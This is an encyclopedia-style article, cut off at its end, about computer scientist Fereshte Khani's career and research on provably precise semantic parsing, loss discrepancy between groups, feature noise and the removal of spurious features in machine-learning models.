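# Fereshte Khani: career and research, from Stanford and Microsoft to OpenAI

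## Education, career and early work on predictions guaranteed to be correct

Fereshte Khani is a computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs derive rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Khani studied in Iran, at MIT and at Stanford, spent two years at Microsoft, and has worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, since November 2023. Khani's papers date from 2013 to 2023, and most are about how a model can do well on average and still fail badly in particular cases. It may give an answer when it has no basis for one, or make most of its mistakes about one group of people.

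### Career

Khani lists on a personal website a gold medal in the Iranian National Olympiad in Informatics in 2008 and a silver medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics in Plovdiv, Bulgaria, in 2009. According to ivanromanov, a user of the programming forum Codeforces, Iran picked its four-person international team from the national gold medalists, and the 2009 team won one gold and three silver medals. A third place in a regional university programming contest followed in 2010.

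Khani took a bachelor's degree in computer engineering at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, according to *Fereshte Khani*, a profile on The Org, a site that publishes companies' organization charts. Khani's first paper, written at Sharif with M. J. Hosseini, A. A. Abin and H. Beigy, was *An algorithm for discovering clusters of different densities or shapes* (2013). It presents an algorithm for clustering, the task of sorting unlabeled data points into natural groups. The algorithm links each point to neighbors through repeated rounds of feedback until the links stop changing, and each connected piece of the resulting network is a cluster.

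Khani wrote a master's thesis at MIT under Martin Rinard and did a research internship at Google in the summer of 2014. The Org lists Khani at Stanford from September 2016 to August 2021, which fits MIT's date of 2016 for the master's thesis and Stanford's date of 2021 for the doctoral thesis. Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models according to Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang*, supervised the doctorate, and Tatsunori Hashimoto and Omer Reingold sat on the committee. Judging by its title, Khani's doctoral thesis, *Causes, measurement, and mitigation of loss discrepancy* (2021), is about why models make larger errors for some people than for others.

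Khani then worked at Microsoft as a senior applied research scientist from November 2021 to October 2023, and joined OpenAI in November 2023. Khani's website in January 2026 and The Org in April 2026 both listed Khani as a researcher at OpenAI.

Liang is Khani's most frequent co-author and, by Khani's own list of publications, co-wrote every paper from the Stanford period. The other co-authors varied by subject. Rinard worked on the 2016 paper about guaranteed predictions, Noah Goodman on a 2018 paper about language games, and Aditi Raghunathan on the first fairness paper, in 2019. Sang Michael Xie led a 2021 paper on unlabeled data. In 2022 Khani shared first authorship of MaskTune, a method against misleading features, with S. Asgari and A. Khani. Marco Tulio Ribeiro co-wrote both 2023 papers from the Microsoft period. Khani was also one of many co-authors of Stanford's 2021 report on foundation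 models.

### Who paid for the research

Liang received two grants related to this work. The first came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, gives the amount as $255,160 and the project's title as "Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness". In his proposal, Liang complained that most systems cannot detect when an input is unlike anything they were built for, and make predictions anyway. The 2016 paper is listed first among the project's publications, and its acknowledgments section credits both a Future of Life award and the US National Science Foundation.

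The acknowledgments of *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (Khani, Raghunathan and Liang, 2019) and of the fairness paper that followed in 2020 instead credit an Open Philanthropy Project award, which they do not identify further. The award is probably the grant that Open Philanthropy describes in *Stanford University* (2017). That grant provided $1,337,600 over four years from July 2017 for Liang and about three graduate students to work on AI safety and alignment. One of its aims was to bring younger researchers into the field. Liang planned to begin with four topics, including "knowing what you don't know", which was already the theme of Khani's work at MIT. Fairness was not among the four, but the funder deliberately left the agenda open.

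### Four terms

A *feature* is a piece of information about an example that a model may use to make a prediction, such as a loan applicant's income or a word in a typed question. *Loss* is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. In the simplest version, it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training usually means adjusting a model until its average loss over the training examples is low.

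Average loss is of limited help to someone who must act on a single answer. "What is one to do with an 80 percent reliable system?" Liang asked in an interview included in Kumar's profile. Liang's example was someone asking how many painkillers to take. A system that answers "don't know" to that question does less harm than one that guesses. Researchers call withholding an answer in this way *abstention*, or selective classification.

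A single accuracy figure is not enough to describe a system that can decline to answer. *Precision* is the share of the system's answers that are correct. *Recall*, as the 2016 paper uses the word, is the share of all test questions that the system answers correctly. If a system faces 100 questions, declines 40 and gets 57 of the other 60 right, its precision is 95% and its recall is 57%. A system that never answers makes no mistakes, so high precision means little without the recall figure.

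### The unanimity rule

In the MIT thesis *Learning precise partial semantic mappings via linear algebra*, Khani (2016) asked whether a system could learn to interpret parts of a sentence with absolute certainty. This put precision first, whereas most language systems of the time aimed at accuracy and treated precision as secondary. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) developed the same idea in the conference paper *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*.

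The task is semantic parsing, which means turning a question in ordinary English into a formal query that a computer can run against a database. The paper simplifies it. A phrase is a bag of words, with the order thrown away, and the output is a bag of predicates, the building blocks of the query. Each word contributes a fixed set of predicates, possibly none, and the output for a phrase is the sum of what its words contribute. Take three training examples:

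- *cities in Iowa* gives {city, IA}
- *cities in Ohio* gives {city, OH}
- *area of Iowa* gives {area, IA}

The data do not specify which word produces which predicate. "Iowa" must produce IA and "Ohio" must produce OH, but the predicate "city" could come from "cities" or "in", and the predicate "area" could come from "area" or "of". Two choices with two options each leave exactly four mappings that fit the data.

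Khani and colleagues keep all four instead of picking the most plausible one, as a conventional learner would. Their system answers a new question only if all four give the same output. For *area of Ohio*, all four give {area, OH}, because it makes no difference whether "area" or "of" carries the predicate when both words are present. The system abstains on *cities of Ohio*, even though any English speaker understands it, because the four give four different outputs.

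The answers are provably correct if the family of mappings under consideration includes the true mapping and the training examples are right. The true mapping then fits the training examples, so it is one of the mappings the system has kept. If all the kept mappings give the same output, that output is the true one. The system also abstains only when necessary, because where the kept mappings differ, at least two outputs fit the training examples and choosing between them would be a guess.

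The argument does not require new questions to resemble the training questions. Ordinary statistical guarantees usually do, and they no longer hold when conditions change. Here, an adversary who gives the system a skewed selection of correctly labeled examples can make it abstain more often but cannot make it answer wrongly.

### Why two mappings are enough

Four mappings are easy to check one by one, but a real dataset leaves far too many, and infinitely many if fractional contributions are allowed. The paper's main technical result is that checking two of them is enough.

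The training phrases form a matrix S, with one row per phrase and one column per word, and the outputs form a matrix T. A mapping is a matrix M whose entries count how many times each word produces each predicate, and it fits the data when SM = T. If the entries must be whole numbers, finding M requires solving an integer program, which can take very long. Khani and colleagues therefore let the entries be any non-negative numbers. This adds mappings to the set and makes unanimity harder to reach, so it can lower recall but never precision.

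In the Ohio example, the enlarged set is a square. Let t be the share of "city" that comes from the word "cities", with 1 − t coming from "in", and let u be the share of "area" that comes from the word "area", with 1 − u coming from "of". Every pair of values between 0 and 1 fits the data. Suppose two points drawn at random from inside the square are (0.3, 0.6) and (0.45, 0.5). For *area of Ohio*, both mappings give the predicate "area" a total of 1 (0.6 + 0.4 and 0.5 + 0.5), so the system answers. For *cities of Ohio*, the first mapping gives 0.3 of "city" and 0.4 of "area", while the second gives 0.45 and 0.5, so the system abstains.

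Two random mappings could agree by luck on a question where others in the full set differ, but the probability is zero. If the first mapping is M₁ and the second is M₁ + D, where D is a random shift, their outputs for a question x are equal only if xD = 0. When the full set is not unanimous on x, the shifts that satisfy this equation form a slice with fewer dimensions than the region from which D is drawn. A random shift has zero probability of landing in that slice, just as a random point in a disc has zero probability of falling exactly on a given line. The proof requires M₁ to lie in the interior of the set, with room to move in every direction the data leave open. One linear program, solved during training, finds such a point. Answering a question afterwards takes two matrix multiplications.

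Dropping the non-negativity condition as well gives a version that one can do by hand. The system can then answer exactly those questions whose word counts it can build by adding and subtracting training phrases:

*area of Ohio* = *cities in Ohio* − *cities in Iowa* + *area of Iowa*

On the right "cities" and "in" cancel, and so does "Iowa". The same sum on the outputs gives the answer:

{city, OH} − {city, IA} + {area, IA} = {area, OH}

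In symbols, if x = aS for some list of coefficients a, then xM = aSM = aT. The final expression does not contain M, so every mapping that fits the data gives the same result. Researchers can also use this version to choose which examples to label, since a phrase that is already a combination of earlier ones adds no information. With examples chosen this way, the system reached the same recall with half as many labels.

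### The test on geography questions

GeoQuery is a standard collection of 880 questions about US geography, such as "what river runs through the most states", each with its correct formal query. Khani and colleagues trained on 600 and tested on 280. They replaced place names with their types, which left 172 different words and 57 predicates. They also used pairs of adjacent words in place of single words, because "largest" corresponds to a different predicate in "largest river" than in "largest city".

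Precision was 100% at every training set size they tried. With all 600 examples, the system recovered the right predicates for 70% of the test questions. In 84% of those cases, there was only one way to assemble the predicates into a query of a form seen in training, so recall on complete queries was 59%.

The best parser on this dataset at the time, published by Liang, Michael Jordan and Dan Klein in 2011, reached 91.1% on both precision and recall. It got about 255 of the 280 questions right and 25 wrong, with no guarantee that any single answer was correct. The unanimity system got about 165 right and none wrong, and declined the rest. Khani and colleagues say the figures are not quite comparable because the earlier parsers relied on more hand-designed features.

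The perfect score on GeoQuery proves less than the theorem does. The theorem assumes that words contribute fixed meanings that simply add up, which is not true of real English, and the researchers acknowledge that their modeling assumptions are incorrect for this data. The 100% is therefore a measured result, not a guarantee. A parser that erred once in every hundred answers would still have about one chance in five of giving 165 answers without a mistake. The researchers had also fitted the setup to the dataset to some degree, for example by merging two predicates and discarding training examples that did not fit.

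Recall is the more practical limit. A system that declines four questions in ten would irritate most users, and GeoQuery covers only a narrow domain. The system must abstain whenever a question contains a word that never occurred in training, because the data do not constrain that word's meaning. Errors in the training data further reduce the number of questions it can answer. The whole-number version of the method can keep its guarantee if someone supplies an upper limit on the number of errors, but it must then retain every mapping that fits the data to within that limit.

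The paper responds that the method need not be used alone. An ordinary parser could answer every question while the unanimity check certified 59% of the answers. In critical applications, the check could instead run first and pass everything it did not certify to a human. This seems a fair defense, and it suits work in which a wrong answer does far more harm than a delay.

Khani returned to the rule in the doctoral thesis, presenting it as a remedy for unequal errors. Khani reasoned that a system with no wrong answers has no difference in errors between groups, though it could still abstain more often for one group. On the website, Khani writes that as models become more complicated, checking all the consistent ones stops being possible. MaskTune, from 2022, requires only two models to agree.

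### Abstention in language models

Large language models are far too large for anyone to check every model that fits the data, and current methods use estimates of confidence. Getting the models to abstain at all has been hard. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets that included unanswerable and underspecified questions, and found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) partly blames scoring, because a test that counts only correct answers rewards a lucky guess and gives nothing for "don't know". The survey of the field in *Twin Worlds* (2026) still includes agreement between several models as one family of methods. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning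 to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared training a model to abstain by itself with training it only to answer well and using a separate confidence score to decide which answers to withhold. When both answered equally often, the second approach had an average error rate 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than three methods of the first kind. It also lets an operator trade recall for precision by moving the confidence threshold, without retraining, though no threshold guarantees that a given answer is correct.

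## Why a model's errors fall more heavily on some groups

A model with a low average loss can still make most of its mistakes about one group of people. In the doctoral thesis *Causes, measurement, and mitigation of loss discrepancy*, Khani uses the term *loss discrepancy* for a difference in loss between groups, or between similar people from different groups. Khani studied it mainly in a 2019 paper about measuring the gap and a 2020 paper about one of its causes. A separate paper covers another cause, reliance on misleading features.

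### Measuring the gap when nobody recorded the groups

The usual check is to pick groups in advance, such as men and women, and compare their losses. That is impossible if nobody recorded sex or race, and it can miss combinations. A model that does well on Black men and white women and badly on Black women and white men can look even-handed by race and by sex. In *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, the 2019 paper, Khani and colleagues therefore considered every possible group at once:

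maximum weighted loss discrepancy = max over groups g of w(g) · |E[loss | g] − E[loss]|

Here E[loss] is the average loss over everyone, E[loss | g] is the average within group g, and w(g) is a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the group counts. A group is any set of people definable from the data, including "everyone the model got wrong". The usual comparison of men and women is the special case where w is 1 for those two groups and 0 for all others.

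If all groups count equally, regardless of size, no method can reliably estimate the largest gap between a group's average loss and the overall average from a sample. Suppose this gap is below one half in some population, and a tiny fraction of two new kinds of people is added, one with loss 1 and one with loss 0. The overall average lies between 0 and 1, so it differs from the loss of at least one new kind by one half or more, and the largest gap rises to at least one half. But if the newcomers are rare enough, a sample of any given size will probably contain none of them, and so will not show that the gap has changed.

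Giving smaller groups less weight removes the problem, because a very rare group can no longer contribute much. Khani and colleagues set w(g) to the group's share of the population raised to a power k, with k above 0 and at most 1. This also makes the calculation short. A hundred people form about 10³⁰ groups, but among groups of a given size, the one with the highest average loss consists of the people with the highest individual losses. So it is enough to sort people by loss and try each cut-off, treating the people above it as one candidate group and those below it as another.

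Suppose 10 of 100 people have loss 1 and the other 90 have loss 0, so the average is 0.1. The ten people at the top of the list have an average loss of 1, a gap of 0.9. With k = 1/2, their weight is the square root of their share of the population, √0.1 or about 0.316, and the weighted gap is 0.285. No other cut-off gives a larger weighted gap. The top five have the same gap but a smaller weight, which gives 0.201. The top twenty have a larger weight but a gap of only 0.4, which gives 0.179.

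The square-root weighting is useful because it connects the gap to the *loss variance*, the average squared distance between each person's loss and the overall average. In the example, the variance is 0.09 and its square root is 0.3, just above the weighted gap of 0.285. Khani and colleagues proved that the square root of the variance is never below the weighted gap and cannot be far above it (at most 0.75 in the example). Lowering the variance therefore lowers the upper limit on the weighted gap for every group, including groups that nobody has named.

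That ceiling is too high to be useful for small groups. Dividing 0.285 by a group's weight gives the upper limit on its gap. The limit is 0.57 for a group that makes up a quarter of the population, but 2.8 for one that makes up 1%, even though the gap can't exceed 1 when losses run from 0 to 1. A smaller k protects small groups better but needs far more data. Under the paper's guarantee, halving the estimation error takes 64 times as many people at k = 1/2 and about 1,000 times as many at k = 1/4.

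### A penalty on unequal losses

The link to variance suggests that fairer models can be trained by minimizing the average loss plus a penalty proportional to the loss variance. Minimizing variance alone would not be enough, since a model that is equally wrong about everyone has zero variance. Khani and colleagues computed the variance separately for each true label, because refusing a loan to someone who would repay does a different kind of harm from lending to someone who would not.

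They trained logistic regression models, a simple kind of classifier, on four standard datasets about crime rates, income, credit and reoffending. The penalty halved the loss variance while average loss rose by only 2–3%. They also tried a version for data that includes sensitive attributes. It averages the losses within each combination of race, age and gender, and penalizes only the variance between those averages. This "coarse" variance fell by half while loss rose by 1–2%.

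They compared the coarse version with earlier methods by Zafar and co-authors and by Hardt and co-authors on COMPAS, a widely used dataset of criminal defendants in which the task is to predict who will reoffend. A false positive is someone wrongly predicted to reoffend, and a false negative is someone who reoffends after being predicted not to. The gaps are between Black and white defendants, in percentage points.

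| Method | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.8% | 18 | 30 |
| Zafar and co-authors | 66.1% | 3 | 11 |
| Hardt and co-authors | 64.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Coarse variance penalty, weaker | 66.1% | 2 | 10 |
| Coarse variance penalty, stronger | 65.6% | 4 | 4 |

At equal accuracy, each gap is only one point smaller with the penalty than with the method of Zafar and co-authors. The penalty's greater advantage is that it covers all combinations of race, age and gender at once, while the earlier methods handle each attribute separately. The comparison provides no evidence for the other version of the penalty, which is meant for data without any record of race or sex.

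### Equal noise, unequal errors

In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang (2020) showed that a model's errors can differ between groups even when no group has less data, noisier data or biased labels, the problems researchers usually blame. They assumed a learner with unlimited data and correct labels, and a single linear rule that connects the true features to the outcome for everybody. The only flaw is *feature noise*, random error in the recorded features that averages out to zero and is equally large for every individual.

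An exam score is a noisy measure of what a student knows. A student with a very high score probably knows a lot and had a good day, so the best estimate of the student's knowledge is somewhat lower than the score. For a very low score, it is somewhat higher. A line fitted to noisy data is therefore flatter than the true one. With a single feature, its slope shrinks by the factor Var(z) / (Var(z) + Var(u)), where z is the true value and u is the noise. The flatter line pulls every prediction towards the average of the whole population, which causes a systematic error for any group whose average differs from that of the population.

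In the paper's example, the quantity to predict is the true value itself. Two thirds of people belong to a majority whose true values have mean 1 and variance 0.5. The rest belong to a minority with mean 4 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 1 for everyone. (The paper's text at one point makes the group with mean 4 the larger one, but its numbers only come out right this way round.) The overall mean is 2. The variance of the true values is 8/3, of which 2/3 comes from spread within the groups and 2 from the distance between them. The slope is then (8/3) / (8/3 + 1) = 8/11, and the fitted line is

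prediction = 8/11 · x + 6/11

where x is the recorded value. An average member of the majority has a true value of 1 and gets 14/11, which is 3/11 too high. An average member of the minority has a true value of 4 and gets 38/11, which is 6/11 too low. The minority fares worse because the majority has more influence on where the overall mean lies. If the minority's mean were below the majority's, the same mechanism would overestimate it, which is welcome in a university application and unwelcome in a prediction of crime.

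Telling the model which group each person belongs to brings the average error in each group to zero, but the model then makes different predictions for people with the same true value. Khani and Liang obtain the line 0.4x + 0.6, with an extra 1.8 for members of the minority. For people with a true value of 3, the model predicts an average of 1.8 if they are in the majority and 3.6 if they are in the minority.

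Two definitions separate what improved from what got worse. *Statistical loss discrepancy* is the difference between the average losses of the two groups, |E[loss | g = 1] − E[loss | g = 0]|. *Counterfactual loss discrepancy* is the average of |L₀ − L₁|, where L₀ and L₁ are the losses that a person with given true features could expect as a member of one group or of the other. Loss can mean the squared error here, or simply the true value minus the prediction, which shows whether the model underestimates someone. For the example, the paper's formulas give:

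| | Group unknown to the model | Group known to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, majority | 3/11 too high | 0 |
| Average error, minority | 6/11 too low | 0 |
| Mean squared error, majority | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Mean squared error, minority | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Difference between two people with the same true value | 0 | 1.8 |

Using group membership makes the predictions more accurate for both groups, but it also means judging people partly by their group's average. The noisier the features, the more weight the model puts on the group. More data does not help, because the example already assumes unlimited data. Khani and Liang suggest measuring the same feature repeatedly, for example by having a student sit two versions of a test. The differences between the measurements show how large the noise is, which makes it possible to correct for it.

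Economists who studied discrimination in hiring had already made similar observations in the 1970s, as Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024) point out in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*. Khani and Liang added exact formulas for any number of features. The gap in average error depends on the difference between the groups' means, and the gap in squared error depends mainly on the difference between their variances. They also worked out what happens when the population changes.

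### Three datasets and a changing population

Khani and Liang tested the theory on three sets of records, predicting crime rates in 1,994 US communities, final grade averages for 20,798 law students and final grades for 649 secondary school students. They grouped the communities by race, the school students by sex, and the law students by race and, separately, by sex. They either added equal random noise to every feature except group membership or deleted features one after another, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

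When the model was not given the group, noise widened the gap in average error in every case except law students grouped by sex, where the two groups' average grades were almost identical to begin with. The gap in squared error grew for the communities and for law students grouped by race, 86% of whom were white. Letting the model use the students' race stopped that gap from growing, as the formulas predict for groups of very different size. Real data break several of the theory's assumptions, since the relationships are not linear and the original features are already imperfect. The experiments therefore test whether extra noise has the predicted effects, but give little indication of how much of the gap in an existing system is due to noise.

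Groups can also become more alike over time, for instance if schooling improves for one of them. If a model doesn't use group membership, its gap in average error then disappears at once, because that gap depends on how the groups differ today. A model that uses membership has learned the old difference as a fixed bonus, 1.8 in the example, and keeps adding it until new data dilute the old. If one batch of old data is followed by K equally large batches from the changed population, about 1/(K + 1) of the original gap is left, or a tenth after nine new batches. Khani and Liang found the same slow decline when they reweighted the real datasets to make the groups' means equal.

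### Objections to the two definitions

Khani and Liang discuss several objections to the definitions. One is that statistical loss discrepancy is only as reliable as the sample used to measure it. A lender's records, for example, cover only the people who received loans. If the lender approved only the safest applicants from one group, a model will look almost perfect for that group. Khani and Liang concede that a small gap in such a dataset does not guarantee a small gap when the model is used.

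A deeper objection to counterfactual loss discrepancy comes from statisticians such as Paul Holland and David Freedman, who held that it makes no sense to speak of the effect of race or sex on an outcome, because nobody can define what the same person would be like with a different race or sex. Khani and Liang answer that social scientists study changeable things associated with group membership, especially how others perceive a person. For example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how the racial associations of names on résumés affected the chance of an interview. This answer works for an employer reading résumés, but it is less clear what it means for a model that receives group membership only as a 0 or 1.

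A related worry is that comparing people with equal knowledge leaves out any discrimination that affected how much they were able to learn, since race and sex precede nearly everything else in a person's life. Khani and Liang call this a serious problem, but reply that the measure covers only whether the decision-maker adds discrimination of its own, a narrower question close to the one in US law on disparate treatment. That seems right, provided nobody takes a counterfactual gap of zero as proof that a system is fair overall. The measure is also hard to apply because nobody observes true knowledge directly. Khani and Liang assume access to it in order to study the effect of noise, and offer no way to measure the counterfactual gap in a real system.

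### Later work on faulty features

Akpinar and colleagues studied a more severe defect than noise that averages out to zero. In their setting, a feature is recorded as zero for some people, and nothing marks the value as missing. US agencies often hold medical claims for people on public insurance but not for the privately insured, so a privately insured person who had treatment looks the same in the data as someone who had none. In theory, this can shift a model's selections in either direction. In their experiments on census income data and on COMPAS, hiding values of important features such as working hours or prior convictions led the model to select fewer people from the affected group. They also trained a model on a US county's birth records to predict which newborns child protective services would later remove from their families. When they blanked out behavioral health data for mothers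 without Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, the model flagged families on Medicaid about 10% more often.

The standard fixes did not work reliably. Dropping the health features reversed the gap between the insurance groups and, at low selection rates, raised the share of Black families flagged. Training only on complete records recovered the correct rule for COMPAS but made the disparity worse, because the model still received faulty inputs when it made predictions. The researchers' method corrects the training loss for the estimated rate of missing values and fills in a better value than zero at prediction time. In tests on partly artificial outcomes, it reduced the disparity considerably with no visible loss of accuracy.

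Errors in recorded group membership can hide a gap between groups. Auditors who lack data on race often infer it with statistical proxies. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that the resulting errors shrink the estimated disparities towards the majority group, even when the proxy is usually right.

Equal noise does not always widen a gap between groups, either. In *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined noise that engineers add to protect personal data. They compared how easily the best possible classifier could tell positive from negative cases within each group. In one constructed example, noise of variance 1 roughly triples the difference between the groups, from 1.3 to 3.9. In another, the same noise cuts it from 11.1 to 0.3, but only because the group that was easier to classify loses most of its advantage.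 Noise can shrink the difference here because the groups are unequal from the start, whereas Khani and Liang's features start out perfect, so noise can only open a gap. On census data on income, with the groups defined by sex, they found that added noise barely changed the difference.

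## What happens when a misleading feature is removed

A program that scores online comments for toxicity should give "some people are Muslim" and "some people are Christian" the same score. In 2018 Dixon and co-authors showed that a trained neural network can score them differently, and Khani opened a post on the Stanford AI Lab blog with this problem. The identity term, "Muslim" or "Christian", is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. The features that do determine the answer are called *core features*.

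Removing a spurious feature, for example by masking identity terms, often lowers accuracy. Researchers had two explanations for this. One is that the core features may be noisy, as in Khani and Liang's 2020 paper, so even the best possible model gains from extra information. The other is that the removal may damage the core features, as when an algorithm that strips signs of gender from a photo of a weightlifter also blots out the weights. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2021) showed that accuracy can fall even when neither explanation applies.

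### What a model assumes about things it never saw

Their argument is about *overparameterized models*, which have more adjustable numbers than training examples, so many settings fit the data perfectly. The unanimity system from 2016 kept all of these settings, but ordinary training produces only one. In linear regression, gradient descent (the standard step-by-step training procedure) tends to arrive at the *minimum-norm solution*, the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit. Khani and Liang studied this solution because earlier work suggested that training deep networks tends to produce similar solutions.

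In their example, three core features determine the target exactly, and they also determine the spurious feature s:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃

s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃

The three core features already contain all the information in s. The only training example is z = (1, 0, 0), which has s = 1 and y = 2.

Without s, the minimum-norm solution puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on the other two features, so the sum of squares is 4. With s available, the model can fit the example by putting a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which lowers the sum to 2. But s also depends on z₂ and z₃, so the prediction z₁ + s equals 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The training data contain no information about z₂ and z₃. The model without s gives both a weight of 0, which happens to be correct. Adding s in effect gives them weights of 2 and −2, which is badly wrong.

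| New example | True value | Prediction without s | Prediction with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| z = (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Removing s therefore hurts a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps a group whose members differ mainly in z₃. (The prose of the paper and the blog post mistakenly swaps the two groups.) If z₂ and z₃ are uncorrelated and average zero, removing s raises a group's mean squared error only when the variance of z₂ is more than three times that of z₃.

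The paper's main theorem covers any number of core features. Both models are exactly right in the directions that the training data cover, so all their errors come from the other directions. The weight on s, however, depends only on the covered directions. Each group has an ideal weight on s that would minimize its error, and keeping s helps the group exactly when the learned weight is closer to this ideal than zero is. In the example, the learned weight is 1. Keeping s therefore helps a group that varies only in z₂, whose ideal weight is 1, and hurts a group that varies only in z₃, whose ideal weight is −1.

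### Balanced data and second spurious features

A common precaution is to balance the data so that toxic and harmless comments are equally common for every identity term. Khani and Liang proved that this is not enough, because removing s can raise or lower the error, depending on the core features, even if s and y are statistically independent in both the training and test data.

One of their examples has y = z₁ + z₃ and s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄, with two training examples, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Both have s = 1, but y is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so s doesn't help tell them apart. The minimum-norm solution still gives s a weight of 1/3, because that lowers the sum of squared weights from 1 to 2/3. On the new examples (0, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1), which have the same values of s and y as the training pair, the model without s is more accurate, with errors of 1 and 0 compared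 with 4/3 and 1/3 for the model with s. But on (0, −2, 1, −4) and (−1, −1, 1, −4), which also have those values of s and y, the model with s is exactly right and the model without it is off by 1 each time.

Removing one spurious feature can also increase a model's reliance on another. Suppose the target is again 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and the training example is again (1, 0, 0), but there are two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. The minimum-norm solution puts a weight of 2/3 on each of z₁, s₁ and s₂. Removing s₂ raises the weight on s₁ to 1. The implied weight on z₂ then falls from −2 to −3, further from its true value of 2, so predictions get worse for a group that varies mainly in z₂, for which they were already poor.

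### Earrings, digits and toxic comments

Khani and Liang then tested whether nonlinear models trained on real data behave the same way. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos with 40 labeled attributes, to predict whether a person wears lipstick. The spurious feature was a separate yes-or-no input for earrings. They trained a small neural network on 1,000 labeled photos, with and without that input, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The last column of the table shows the results of a remedy described below.

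| Group | Share of photos | Accuracy with earrings entry | Accuracy without it | Self-training, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Average accuracy falls by only one point, but it rises by almost 26 points for the group with only earrings and falls by 11 for the group with both. Accuracy falls for the people who fit the usual pattern, and they make up two thirds of the photos. As in the theory, "removal" here means only that the model loses the entry that indicates earrings, which are still visible in the picture.

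The second dataset, Double-MNIST, places two handwritten digits side by side. The model must read the left one, and the right one is the same digit 90% of the time. Removing the right digit's label lowered average accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.8% on matching pairs and rose from 53.4% to 64.1% on non-matching pairs. The average fell even though the two digits occupy separate halves of the image. The gap between the models with and without that label shrank as the training set grew, which fits the explanation that missing data cause the effect.

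For toxic comments, the researchers masked 17 identity terms and trained a simple classifier on 500 labeled comments. Average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%, but it became more equal across the terms. The largest difference in accuracy between any two terms fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points on toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points on harmless ones. Accuracy changed most for comments containing "gay", rising by 19 points on harmless comments and falling by 40 points on toxic ones. The classifier therefore raised fewer false alarms about gay people but missed much more abuse aimed at them.

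Robustness is still a reason to remove spurious features. Khani and Liang also measured *robust accuracy*, which counts a prediction as correct only if it stays correct for every possible value of the spurious feature. Removing the feature raised robust accuracy from 66.7% to 82.5% on CelebA, from 47.3% to 92.1% on Double-MNIST, and from 74.9% to 89.0% on toxic comments. Without the feature, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. Khani and Liang also proved that, in the linear setting, the model with the feature always has the larger robust error.

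The evidence that removing one spurious feature makes a model rely more on another is weaker. When the researchers removed hair color from a CelebA model that also used earrings, robust accuracy against changes in the earrings entry fell from 68.5% to 66.7%, and accuracy for the earrings-only group fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are small.

### Removing the feature with the help of unlabeled data

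*Self-training* means training a model on examples that another model has labeled. Khani and Liang adapted a version called robust self-training. They first train a model that uses the spurious feature and let it label a large set of unlabeled examples. A second model, which never receives the feature, then learns from both the original labels and the new ones.

In the three-feature example, the first model's predictions equal 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. Given enough varied unlabeled examples, the second model can learn those three weights directly, without s. The paper proves that in the linear setting the two models then make identical predictions. Changes in s don't affect the second model, but it has the same wrong weight on z₃, because self-training preserves the first model's assumptions whether they are right or wrong.

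The experimental results only partly match the theory. On CelebA, self-training recovered most of the lost average accuracy, while each group's accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained without the earrings entry. This is better than the theory guarantees, because the earrings-only group kept its gain. On Double-MNIST, average accuracy returned to 92.7%, but accuracy on non-matching pairs fell back to 56.7%, erasing most of that group's improvement.

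On toxic comments, self-training recovered only about half of the small loss, reaching 89.6%. Khani and Liang examined the errors and found two reasons, neither of which unlabeled data can fix. Some remarks are toxic about one group and harmless about another, so the correct label can depend partly on the identity term. Some of the human labels were also biased; for example, annotators had marked "username is gay" as toxic.

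### In-N-Out: using extra information in new places

*In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which Khani co-wrote and which appeared at a conference in 2021, used self-training for a related problem. Labels for satellite images are scarce in many African countries, so a model may have to learn from labeled images of other continents. Auxiliary information such as climate data is cheap and available everywhere, but the link between climate and land cover may differ between regions.

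The researchers compared two ways of using such information. A model can take it as an additional input, or it can learn to predict it from the image as a warm-up exercise before learning the real task. The warm-up, called pre-training, needs no labels for the real task, so it can include images from the new region. In-N-Out combines the two:

1. Train a model that takes the auxiliary information as input, and let it label unlabeled examples from the familiar region.
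2. Pre-train a second model to predict the auxiliary information from images of both regions.
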